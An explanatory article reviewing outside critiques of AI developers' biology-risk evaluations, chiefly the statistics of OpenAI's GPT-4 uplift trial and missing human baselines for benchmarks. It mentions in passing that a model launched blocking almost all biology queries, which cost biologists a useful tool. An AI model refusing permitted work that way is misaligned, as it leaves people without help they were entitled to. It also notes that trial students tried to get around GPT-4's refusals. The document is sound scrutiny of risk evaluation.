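# Outside critiques of AI developers' published biology risk findings

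## What developers publish about biological risk and what they withhold

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. All three publish scores and conclusions, but they usually withhold the questions, the marking schemes and much of the method. Since early 2024, a small number of outsiders have checked the published material for mistakes, and some but not all of their criticisms have held up. They have rerun the statistics, asked how human experts would have scored, and compared each company's conclusion with its evidence.

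The main public document is the system card, a report that a developer issues with a new model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that companies also call these reports "model cards" and cite the test results to support claims about how risky a model is. A card covers much more than weapons. OpenAI's card for its o1 model (2024) has a scorecard at the top, with ratings from low to critical, and then covers training data, refusals of harmful requests, invented facts, fairness and dangerous capabilities.

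OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on a near-final version of o1 rather than the version it released, arguing that the later changes were small. The American and British government AI safety institutes also tested a version of the model, but OpenAI left their evaluations out of the o1 system card. Both details matter to anyone hoping to check the card.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports in addition to system cards. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February, and new ones are due every three to six months. It covers all the company's models, including those that only staff use, and discusses safeguards as well as capabilities. Its discussion of capabilities relies heavily on the system cards, so the cards remain the place to look for test results.

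### Three kinds of test

The cheapest biology test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions scored by a program or against a marking scheme. In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists try to get dangerous help from the model and then judge how good the help was. In an uplift trial, one group of people works on a task with the model, another works on the same task with only the internet, and the developer compares their results.

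Only the trial directly measures how much help the model gives. A benchmark shows which questions the model can answer, and red-teaming gives the opinions of a few specialists, so the developer still has to infer from either result what an attacker could do with the model.

A harmless example with invented numbers makes the vocabulary easier to learn. A company worries that its model could help amateurs repair bicycles, so it gives 50 of them a broken gear hub and access to the model. A control group of another 50 gets the same hub and access to the internet. If 30 people in the first group fix the hub and 20 in the control group do, the uplift is 20 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. Both figures are correct, but they can leave quite different impressions.

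Next the company gives the model a written repair quiz, and the model scores 70%. That number means little without a human baseline, the score people get on the same quiz. The model looks weak if professional mechanics average 90%, but expert if they average 40%. Its score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and number of attempts the testers allow. With one attempt and no repair manual, the same model might have scored only 50%.

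A threshold is a limit the company sets for itself, such as not selling a model that lets an amateur rebuild a hub unless it first adds safeguards. A rule-out claim is the company's announcement that its tests show the model to be below that threshold. Poor elicitation can undermine such a claim, because a low score may only show that the testers did not try very hard. An information hazard is harm that could come from spreading something true. For example, an accurate account of how to open the most common bicycle lock helps thieves as well as owners who have lost their keys.

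### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) each set two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower threshold concerns novices and known weapons, and the higher one concerns experts and new weapons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets a single misuse threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

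| Developer and version | Novice-level threshold | Expert-level threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High": the model gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | "Critical": the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention |
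| Anthropic, July 2026 | "CB-1": the model significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it | "CB-2": the model replaces the world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to design and deploy a new weapon, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "CBRN uplift 1": the model gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale | No separate level |

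A model could cross one developer's novice threshold and not another's, even though the thresholds look alike. OpenAI's definition covers only creating the threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying it, which adds steps at which a novice can fail. The baselines also differ. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's expert threshold uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A control group recruited in 2026 and using search engines with AI answers built in matches neither baseline.

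Developers also commit to different responses when a model crosses a threshold. At High, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. At Critical, it promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. At CB-1, Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content), vetting of users who want an exemption, and measures against theft of the model. At CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. It also recommends stricter standards for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

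At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, internal experts draft the Risk Report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, then receive it. Their approval is required if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already just as risky.

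Neither policy specifies what score on which test would put a model over a biological threshold. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed this out about OpenAI's policy, which gives no details of the capability tests. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on the evaluations that will determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Somebody therefore has to judge what a score means for the decision, and outsiders have the most trouble following that step.

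Under OpenAI's earlier rule, stated in the o1 scorecard, the company could deploy only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards. A "medium" rating in a 2024 card therefore meant that OpenAI could release the model. In 2025 OpenAI reduced the scheme to two levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as capability that could open new ones.

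Thresholds change, so comparing system cards from different months can mislead. In February 2026 Anthropic described its expert-level threat as moderately resourced groups causing damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) records a revision of the threshold on May 26 in its policy's version history, and the current text refers to well-resourced teams and consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In the June system card for its Mythos 5 model, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." The February verdict was also below the threshold, but under the earlier definition. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic held its judgment on novel weapons "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards of the previous Fable model.

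OpenAI's safety framework may change soon. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was working on a new one. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework and linked to the company's announcement of the April 2025 update.

### What stays private

McCaslin and colleagues quote OpenAI's promise to release the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations and its reasoning for the decision to deploy, and Anthropic's promise to release key information "not including sensitive details." A card typically gives the name of a test, a score or a chart, often the number of questions or participants, and a conclusion. It usually omits the questions themselves, the scoring guide and the exact prompts. McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers often report results from privately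 built tests with limited documentation, and that they sometimes alter published benchmarks without clearly explaining how.

Developers withhold details for several reasons. Anthropic's policy lists legal and contractual obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy, and adds that there may be others. The public safety argument, that the details are an information hazard, is serious, because a good set of test questions on making a weapon, published with its marking guide, would be a partial manual. McCaslin and colleagues accept this argument and propose that developers show the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and print that body's statement in the model card. Developers also have a practical reason to withhold questions, as in all AI testing, because published questions can end up in the training data of later models,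 and a high score may then show only memorization.

These reasons support withholding the questions much more strongly than withholding the method. The number of experts in a red-teaming exercise and the number of attempts a model had at each question seem unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

Anthropic counts a Risk Report as "significantly redacted" if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. It promises that an outside organisation will see a nearly complete text of such a report and review it in full, but only if the report also covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Heavy cuts to the biology evidence would not trigger a review by themselves, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one. Anthropic also commits to disclose the existence of each redaction and to try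 to give a brief reason for it. The table of contents of the February report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]".

Readers cannot detect some errors, however good the card. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported on a lapse that nobody could have worked out from test scores. Anthropic disclosed it in its August Risk Report, where it also downgraded its own February verdict on chemical and biological risk.

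### What the law requires

For years all of this publication was voluntary, and much of it still is. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, along with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If they do, they must describe the redactions, justify them as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

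Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send a full model report to the European Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out of the summary anything that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to make disclosures broadly similar to those California requires.

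These duties require developers to summarise, but give the public no right to the questions or the scoring guides. A company could probably comply with a card that no outsider could recheck. The familiar documents also don't serve as legal filings. Anthropic notes that it uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, not as SB 53 defines it, and that it deals with the statute separately.

### Who the critics are

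Many critics of these reports think the company is hiding a danger. But a company can also overstate the risk, and other people bear the consequences. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it worried about knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons. If that worry was excessive, biologists needlessly lost a useful tool. Critics may also argue only that the published evidence does not support the conclusion, leaving open whether the model is dangerous.

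Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic of large language models, accused OpenAI of understating the result of its 2024 uplift trial with GPT-4. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, has made a narrower charge against several rule-out claims. His employer at the time, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had funded some of the benchmarks he discussed. He has since moved to GovAI, an AI governance research group, and is the corresponding author of STREAM. Two of his STREAM co-authors work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds the kind of tests developers report in their model cards.

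Zach Stein-Perlman writes AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, has examined several developers' biology tests and has also taken money from OpenAI to build a mathematics benchmark. By contrast, Aidan Peppin, a policy researcher at Cohere, which sells language models, argues that the evidence for AI-enabled biological risk is thin. The newest of these critics is a group called MCNAIR. Its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* uses only public evidence to question Anthropic's conclusion that the model falls short of CB-2. One reason it gives is that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important tests.

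## The dispute over statistical significance in OpenAI's GPT-4 study

The complaint that these tests use too few people came up early, over OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), which OpenAI believed to be the largest uplift trial of its kind. The study tested whether GPT-4 helped people find better information about making biological threats. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that none of the differences were statistically significant. Marcus objected that the company had used the wrong statistical test. His central objection is good, but some of the numbers he added are weak. Neither side published the p-value for total accuracy, which would have settled most of the argument.

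### The trial

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use GPT-4 as well as the internet. The others had only the internet, and OpenAI threatened to disqualify any of them who used a chatbot or a search engine's AI features.

The students had the ordinary GPT-4, which refuses many dangerous questions. The experts had a research version that answers them.

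OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each participant worked alone on five tasks, one for each stage. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm, wrote the tasks and used a different biological agent and process in each, so that no participant would end up with instructions for a complete weapon. Participants had up to five hours under supervision and typically took about three.

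OpenAI recorded five outcomes for every task: accuracy (whether the answer contained the key steps), completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry them out), innovation, time taken, and how hard the participant found the task. A virologist from Gryphon scored accuracy, completeness and innovation from 1 to 10 without being told who had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and OpenAI then checked them with an automatic grader. Graders may still have been able to guess who had used GPT-4, because those participants tended to write longer answers.

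Experts with GPT-4 scored on average 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and the difference for students was 0.25 points. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI found no clear effect on innovation, time or difficulty.

Marcus took these results to mean that GPT-4 helps experts much more than beginners. The study can't show that, because the experts and students used different models. By OpenAI's rough count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. The students' 0.25 increase is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much an unrestricted model would help a beginner.

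Some people in the GPT-4 groups never used the model. OpenAI included their scores, reasoning that a real attacker might also ignore it. That choice is defensible, but it probably makes the measured gain smaller than the gain for people who did use GPT-4.

### Fifty tests or one

A result is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce it. Researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference between groups at least as large as the one they saw if the treatment did nothing. By convention, they call the difference significant if p is below 0.05, so about one in 20 tests of a useless treatment will produce a significant result by chance.

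OpenAI compared average scores with and without GPT-4 for each combination of five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts, a total of 50 tests. It used one-sided t-tests, which test only for higher scores with GPT-4, not lower ones. If GPT-4 had no effect, this many tests at the 0.05 level would still produce an average of 2.5 false positives. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 92%.

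The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With a level of 0.05 and 50 tests, each comparison needs a p-value below 0.001. OpenAI applied the correction but doesn't state the level it used, so 0.001 is an inference from the study's design. None of the comparisons was significant after the correction. OpenAI repeated the analysis with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranking of scores instead of their averages, and got the same result.

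However, OpenAI conceded in a footnote to the accuracy result that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and therefore had not corrected for multiple comparisons.

A total can be significant when none of its parts are, mainly because of the looser level, 0.05 instead of 0.001. Averaging also removes some of the noise, since a participant who has bad luck on one task may have good luck on another. Suppose GPT-4 raises every task score by half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average), and one person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. The same gain is then about 0.65 standard deviations of the five-task average, which makes it easier to detect.

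Marcus based his main objection on the footnote. He wrote that statisticians use the Bonferroni correction to guard against "fishing expeditions", in which a researcher without a particular hypothesis tries many comparisons and reports the one that worked. He argued that OpenAI began with one obvious hypothesis, that a language model makes people more accurate, and so needed only one test and no correction. He called the error the opposite of p-hacking, the practice of trying tests until a weak result looks significant, and thought it was probably an honest mistake.

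This is right for the overall question of whether GPT-4 helped at all, which doesn't require 50 separate tests. Several of the 50 also had little to do with the danger. Including self-rated difficulty, for example, made it harder for a gain in accuracy to count as statistically significant.

But OpenAI's tests examined where GPT-4 helped, and the correction was reasonable for that question. If the company had skipped the correction and announced that GPT-4 helps students with magnification at p = 0.03, critics could fairly have replied that one such result in 50 means nothing.

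Total accuracy is also a less obvious choice than Marcus made it sound. OpenAI set out to measure access to dangerous information, and a tool could improve that access by making answers more complete or quicker to find. OpenAI did not report choosing a main outcome in advance. Marcus picked total accuracy after OpenAI had published the results, including a footnote saying that this test would be statistically significant. A more neutral analyst might have planned to test total accuracy and total completeness in each cohort, which would make four tests and give a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0125. OpenAI doesn't give the p-value for total accuracy, so readers can't tell from its report whether the result would meet that threshold.

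The footnote also doesn't specify whose total accuracy it refers to. With 25 people on each side, the students' gain of 0.25 points would be significant at the 0.05 level only if the standard deviation of their average scores were below about 0.53 points, which is remarkably little variation on a scale from 1 to 10. The experts' gain of 0.88 needs only a standard deviation below about 1.86. The footnote therefore almost certainly refers to the experts, or to both cohorts together.

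At the top of the page, OpenAI describes the effect as "at most a mild uplift". If that refers to the experts, their gain was at least 0.47 standard deviations, close to what researchers conventionally call a medium effect. In the appendix, OpenAI also counted how many tasks each expert completed with a score of at least 7 or 8. The difference was not significant, but OpenAI called the effect sizes "moderately large", which someone who had read only the summary would not have expected.

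### What 25 people a side can detect

A test can miss a real effect, and small groups miss more. Statistical power is the chance of catching an effect of a given size. For two groups of *n* people, the smallest gap that a one-sided test will catch 80% of the time, measured in standard deviations, is roughly

(*z* for the significance level + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

where *z* is 1.645 for a level of 0.05 and 3.09 for 0.001. With *n* = 25 the square root is 0.283, so the smallest detectable gap is 0.70 standard deviations at the 0.05 level and 1.11 at 0.001. The table adds a middle case, in which OpenAI would have corrected only for the ten accuracy tests. Its figures come from this formula and the published group sizes, and neither OpenAI nor Marcus gives them.

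| Tests corrected for | Level each test must reach | Smallest gap with 80% power | Chance of catching a gap of 0.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 standard deviations | 55% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.97 standard deviations | 21% |
| 50 | 0.001 | 1.11 standard deviations | 9% |

If GPT-4 improved expert accuracy on a task by half a standard deviation, the fully corrected test would fail to detect the improvement about nine times in ten. The trial was therefore likely to report no significant difference unless GPT-4's effect was very large.

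OpenAI lists statistical power among the study's limitations and writes that 100 participants allowed it to detect "only very large effect sizes". The reasons for the small sample included cost, time, and information hazards. Each participant is one more person who has spent hours researching biological threats, so OpenAI deliberately kept the number low, which made the results less informative.

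OpenAI also made the best argument against its own use of the Bonferroni correction. It pointed out that most modern statistical methods aim to prevent false positives, but in a test meant to warn of danger, a false negative may do much more harm. A false negative might lead a company to release a dangerous model without extra safeguards, whereas a false positive might lead it to add safeguards that a model doesn't need. Bonferroni lowers the risk of false positives by accepting more false negatives, which is the wrong trade-off for what OpenAI called a "tripwire". OpenAI still used the correction for its main statistical result.

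Marcus's second objection was that failing to reject the hypothesis that GPT-4 makes no difference doesn't prove the hypothesis true. This is standard statistics, and the power figures show how much it matters here. The objection applies less to OpenAI's own discussion section than to how other people read the study, because the company wrote there that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats" despite the lack of significance.

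Marcus broke the rule himself when he discussed the students. Few of them scored high, so he wrote that non-experts "aren't so much to be worried about". He took reassurance from a weak result in 25 people, who were using the version of GPT-4 that refuses harmful requests.

### Four experts against one

OpenAI also counted how many people in each group scored at least 8 out of 10, its threshold for increased concern, because a person who gets most of a task right may be more worrying than a small rise in the average. Marcus pointed out that on the formulation task, 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached this threshold, compared with 1 of the 25 without it. He suggested that GPT-4 had made experts four times more likely to succeed, and found it "shocking" that neither OpenAI nor the media had mentioned this.

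The ratio is correct but is based on five people. If GPT-4 had no effect and these five experts would have reached the level anyway, random assignment would still have put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time, according to a one-sided Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts. A rougher test that doesn't account for the small numbers gives about 8%. OpenAI used Barnard's exact test, which is usually better than Fisher's at detecting a difference in a table like this, and found no statistically significant difference on any task.

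An approximate 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.5 to 33, so the data are almost as consistent with the model halving an expert's chances of a high score as with it multiplying them by 30. One more high score in the control group would have cut the ratio from four to two. Marcus also chose formulation from five expert tasks after seeing the results, so even the 17% figure makes his case look stronger than it is.

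"Succeed" is also too strong. In OpenAI's scheme, only a 10 means that someone completed the task, and on every task except ideation, very few people scored 9 or 10. The four experts wrote answers that were close to correct.

Marcus also argued from the high scores that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks. He noted that five coins all land tails only about once in 32 tosses, so the result is significant by "that crude measure". This comparison assumes the five tasks are independent, but they aren't, because the same 50 experts did all of them. If chance had put slightly better researchers in the GPT-4 group, that group would have tended to lead on every task even if GPT-4 didn't help.

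The size of the problem depends on how strongly each person's scores on different tasks are correlated, which OpenAI doesn't report. If the correlation between any two tasks were 0.5, the group with the model would score higher on all five tasks about one time in six, even if the model didn't help. If participants ranked in exactly the same order on every task, this would happen half the time. A sound version of Marcus's argument would require adding up each person's scores before comparing the two groups, which the total-accuracy test already does.

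Marcus quoted a colleague who had read his draft and expected a more sophisticated analysis to show a "massively significant" effect, because 9 of the 10 comparisons across the two cohorts went in the same direction. Nobody had run that analysis. The same dependence weakens this argument, though less severely, since the students and the experts were different people. Marcus also described the 0.88 as an average over five measures, but it is the gain on a single measure, accuracy, averaged over five tasks.

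Marcus's last complaint was that OpenAI had reported neither its p-value nor the name of its test, which he said a competent journal would not accept. OpenAI's page now names the t-test, the Mann-Whitney test and Barnard's test. It also has a table of p-values, but only for the count of high scores summed over the tasks. Marcus may have seen a shorter version. AI Singapore's February 2024 repost of OpenAI's overview can't confirm this because it leaves out the appendix, where most of the statistics are.

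OpenAI's footnote mentions only an adjustment for multiple comparisons. The page now uses the name "Bonferroni" just once, in the appendix, directly after the sentence about t-tests. Marcus used that name, so he may have read the passage and overlooked the sentence about t-tests, or he may have guessed, since Bonferroni is the best-known method. His complaint about the p-value for total accuracy is still valid.

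OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied to him publicly, and no statistician seems to have published a reanalysis, although OpenAI's page offers data for download. Walsh (2024) reported the dispute in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March but overstated OpenAI's concession, saying that the results would have been significant without the correction. OpenAI had conceded this only for total accuracy. Walsh also criticised the study for using just one threat scenario, but Gryphon had used a different agent for each task.

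### How the result reached the public

The phrase "at most a mild uplift" puts an upper limit on how much GPT-4 helps. A non-significant result can't establish such a limit, especially when the test would miss most moderate effects. The caveats on OpenAI's page were fairly thorough, but they came further down than the phrase, which was near the top.

Journalists mostly repeated the phrase, and some made stronger claims. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* didn't mention statistical significance, although it quoted OpenAI's statement that the uplift was not large enough to be conclusive. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator building ‘early warning system’ for AI biological weapon* added to its headline that OpenAI "says it probably won't happen", a forecast the study didn't make. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, wrote in *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk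 is Low* that GPT-4 poses "negligible additional risk", the inference from a null result that Marcus had warned against.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won’t Make a Bioweapon* was more sceptical but reported the experts' gain of 0.88 points as an "8.8% increase in accuracy". The gain is 8.8% of the maximum score of 10. If experts without GPT-4 averaged 5 points, for example, a gain of 0.88 would be an increase of nearly 18%.

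The Verge noticed the footnote within a day. Its report, *OpenAI says there’s only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons*, suggested that the "mild" finding depended on how OpenAI had adjusted the data. But The Verge took the footnote to show a significant advantage for all participants, which is only one possible reading.

The other well-known trial of the time, a red-team study by the think tank RAND, also found no significant difference. Two small trials that find no significant effect are weak evidence that none exists, though readers could easily have taken the results as confirming each other. OpenAI also thought that its results, unlike RAND's, pointed to some benefit for experts.

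### A better analysis

OpenAI could have avoided most of the dispute by naming one main outcome before it saw any scores. Total accuracy among experts would have been a reasonable choice, and the other 49 or so comparisons could have been reported as exploratory and corrected for multiple comparisons. Marcus similarly asked for a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test, one that the researchers commit to publicly in advance. Later researchers have adopted part of this. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a laboratory trial in which blinded scientists judged each result against criteria set beforehand.

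The report should then have given the size of the gain with an interval around it. OpenAI's text gives no standard deviation for the accuracy scores, so this example assumes one of 1.5 points for each participant's five-task average. The 95% interval for the experts' gain would then run from about 0.03 to 1.73 points, and the students' from about −0.60 to 1.10. Unlike the words "not statistically significant", these intervals would show readers that GPT-4 probably helped the experts, possibly by twice the reported average, and that the students' result was compatible with anything from a modest loss to a gain larger than the experts' 0.88.

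Readers still need a stated level of concern to compare an interval with. OpenAI gave a level for an individual score, 8 out of 10, but never said how many additional people would have to reach it, or how far the average would have to rise, before the company acted. It acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. If it had nonetheless committed to treating a one-point gain as serious, the trial in the invented example could not have ruled out a serious effect for either experts or students, because both intervals include one point.

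Marcus would probably have wanted a much lower level, since he argued that even a tiny effect could change the world if it helped one malicious expert make one deadly pathogen. His argument has some merit, because average scores are a poor guide to the rare person who matters most. Taken literally, though, it would make testing pointless, because no trial can show that an effect is exactly zero. A developer who had to rule out any effect could never clear even a harmless model, so somebody has to choose a level above zero and defend it.

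Some researchers would put less weight on statistical significance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with OpenAI's o1 model that was also too small to give significant results, argues that future work should focus more on how a model helps people and less on whether the difference is significant. Walsh made a similar suggestion about the GPT-4 trial. The trial's marking scheme gave no credit for later steps that depended on a missed one, so a participant who made one early mistake could score about as badly as someone who knew nothing. Looking at where participants went wrong would separate these cases and might show which errors GPT-4 corrects. That would help a company design safeguards, but it wouldn't show whether the total effect was large enough to need them.

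OpenAI would need more experts to show that the gain is below one point. If the standard deviation is still the invented 1.5 points and GPT-4 really gives experts half a point, a one-sided test at the 0.05 level would need about 112 experts in each group, instead of 25, to have an 80% chance of showing this. Walsh reports that the company paid its experts $100 an hour, so three hours each would cost about $67,000 in fees, before any spending on vetting, software and security. The information hazard may be harder to accept than the cost, because more than 200 experts would be researching biological threats, half of them with a model that doesn't refuse.

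## Benchmark scores checked against missing human comparisons

A trial with more than 200 experts is too slow and expensive to repeat for every new model, so developers rely heavily on benchmarks, which need no participants. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted the biological tests in the companies' latest system cards. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind.

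Developers have often published benchmark scores without saying how people do on the same questions. Outsiders can sometimes find human scores in the paper that introduced the benchmark, and comparing the two has more than once shown that a seemingly unremarkable score was at expert level. But the human scores also have weaknesses, and the critics who used them made a few mistakes.

### What a failed test can rule out

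In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1. OpenAI claimed that non-experts could not make a biological weapon with the model's help, because the work takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace." It rated the model "medium", which permitted release. If OpenAI had found that the model could help someone with only introductory training make a known biological threat, it would have rated the model "high" and had to add safeguards before releasing it.

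OpenAI was still developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, so it used written tests as an early indicator. Later that year, Righetti examined the three multiple-choice tests behind the claim. He asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a novice in the laboratory, and whether the model clearly failed it. A low score supports a rule-out claim only if both are true.

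Suppose the bicycle company wants to show that its model can't coach an amateur through rebuilding a gear hub. If the model can't name the parts of a hub, it almost certainly can't coach anyone through the job. If it can name them, the company has learned very little, because naming parts is much easier than coaching. The model's failure to design a new hub wouldn't support the company's claim either, since many good mechanics can't design one.

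Righetti's questions are harder to answer than they look because two tests may need different skills, in which case neither is simply easier, and because "fail" needs a standard. Righetti mostly used the expert score, which favors the developer, since a model can be useful to a beginner without equaling an expert. Scores from novices with only the internet would show more directly whether novices could learn anything from the model, but OpenAI published none for the three tests.

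### The evidence about o1-preview

ProtocolQA is part of LAB-Bench, a set of biology benchmarks from the research organisation FutureHouse. Test-takers read published laboratory protocols with deliberately added errors and choose the right correction from a list. Righetti considered it a test of easier laboratory skills, so a clear failure by a model would have been good evidence for OpenAI's claim.

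OpenAI reported a score of 57.4% for its older model, GPT-4o. For o1-preview, it reported 74.5% in a chart and 81% for the final version in the text. It gave no expert score, but FutureHouse had already published one of about 79%, for experts who could use Google. With 108 questions, the margin of error on the 81% is about 7 points either way, so o1-preview and the experts did about equally well. OpenAI doesn't make clear whether the model could also search the internet.

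Righetti attributed the 74.5% score to a near-final o1-preview, but it came from a research version without safety training, which OpenAI calls "pre-mitigation". The near-final candidate for release scored 73.1%. The error doesn't affect his argument, which depends on the 81%.

The tacit-knowledge test came from Gryphon Scientific, which also wrote the tasks for the GPT-4 trial. Its questions cover details that people normally learn from colleagues or by trying a protocol. OpenAI lists it as a check of whether models can "answer as well as experts", but the September card has no expert score for it.

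OpenAI wrote that o1-preview "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o on this benchmark. Righetti noted that the chart showed 69.1% for o1-preview and 66.7% for GPT-4o, and called the increase pretty trivial. His criticism could have been stronger, because the 69.1% again came from the version without safety training, and the version with safety training scored 66.7%, the same as GPT-4o.

The missing expert score was the bigger problem. Experts don't always do well on hard tests, partly because the tests contain mistakes. Righetti pointed out that only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, had uncontroversially correct answers. In MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors. If Gryphon's test had similar faults, a score of 69% might already match an expert's.

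The only clear gap between OpenAI's models and human experts was on Cloning Scenarios, another part of LAB-Bench. Each question describes an experiment in which a biologist cuts, joins and copies pieces of DNA, and the test-taker has to predict the result. OpenAI reported 39.4% for o1-preview without safety training, about halfway between the 20% expected from guessing and the 60% that FutureHouse reported for experts. FutureHouse thought its experts could have done better if they had tried harder, which would widen the gap.

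But answering Cloning Scenarios questions is not clearly easier than helping a novice. Experts need specialised software and typically spend 10 to 60 minutes on each question, and FutureHouse wrote the test to see whether a model could assist professional biologists. Some threats also involve no cloning. A model could get the questions wrong because it loses track of the DNA fragments and still be good at explaining why a beginner's experiment didn't work.

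Righetti also doubted that 39.4% was the best o1-preview could do. The model had to answer in one go, without the software that a person could use to work through the problem step by step. The US AI Safety Institute soon gave o1-preview and other models such tools, but found "no clear effect" on the cloning test. In that pilot study, o1-preview only equalled GPT-4o, while an older Claude 3.5 model scored about 50%, so Righetti still suspected there was room for improvement. On a cyberattack benchmark, a Google team had raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from roughly 5–25% to 75–100% several months after its release by connecting it to debugging tools.

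A novice and a model together may also do better than the model alone. On an earlier set of long biology questions, OpenAI found that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, although GPT-4o seemed to score close to zero by itself. Righetti used this example cautiously because OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking between the two reports.

Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell from these tests whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and that OpenAI might not be able to tell either. He didn't say the model could help a novice make a weapon, and none of this shows that it could.

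OpenAI had also compared its models with people elsewhere in the same card. It showed 44 biology experts pairs of written answers, one from a model and one from a human expert, and asked which was better. They preferred o1-preview's answer 72% of the time for accuracy and 74% of the time for ease of execution in a laboratory. The human answers came from the three best-scoring experts on each question. OpenAI tested a version of o1-preview without safety training, and nobody carried out the procedures. Even so, the result fits poorly with the claim that the model could give beginners little practical help.

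### Thirteen out of 33

Righetti noticed that four of the five scores in OpenAI's cloning chart were exactly 39.4%. He thought this was unlikely to be chance and wondered whether something was wrong with the measurement, though he added that the test had only 41 questions.

A score on a small test has to match a whole number of correct answers, which makes it easy to check. Sixteen out of 41 is 39.0%, and 17 out of 41 is 41.5%, so no model could score 39.4% on 41 questions. OpenAI writes that it used 33 questions, which fits both 39.4% (13 correct) and the fifth score, 36.4% (12 correct), so Righetti had the wrong count. FutureHouse keeps part of LAB-Bench private, so 41 is probably the size of the full set and 33 the size of the public part.

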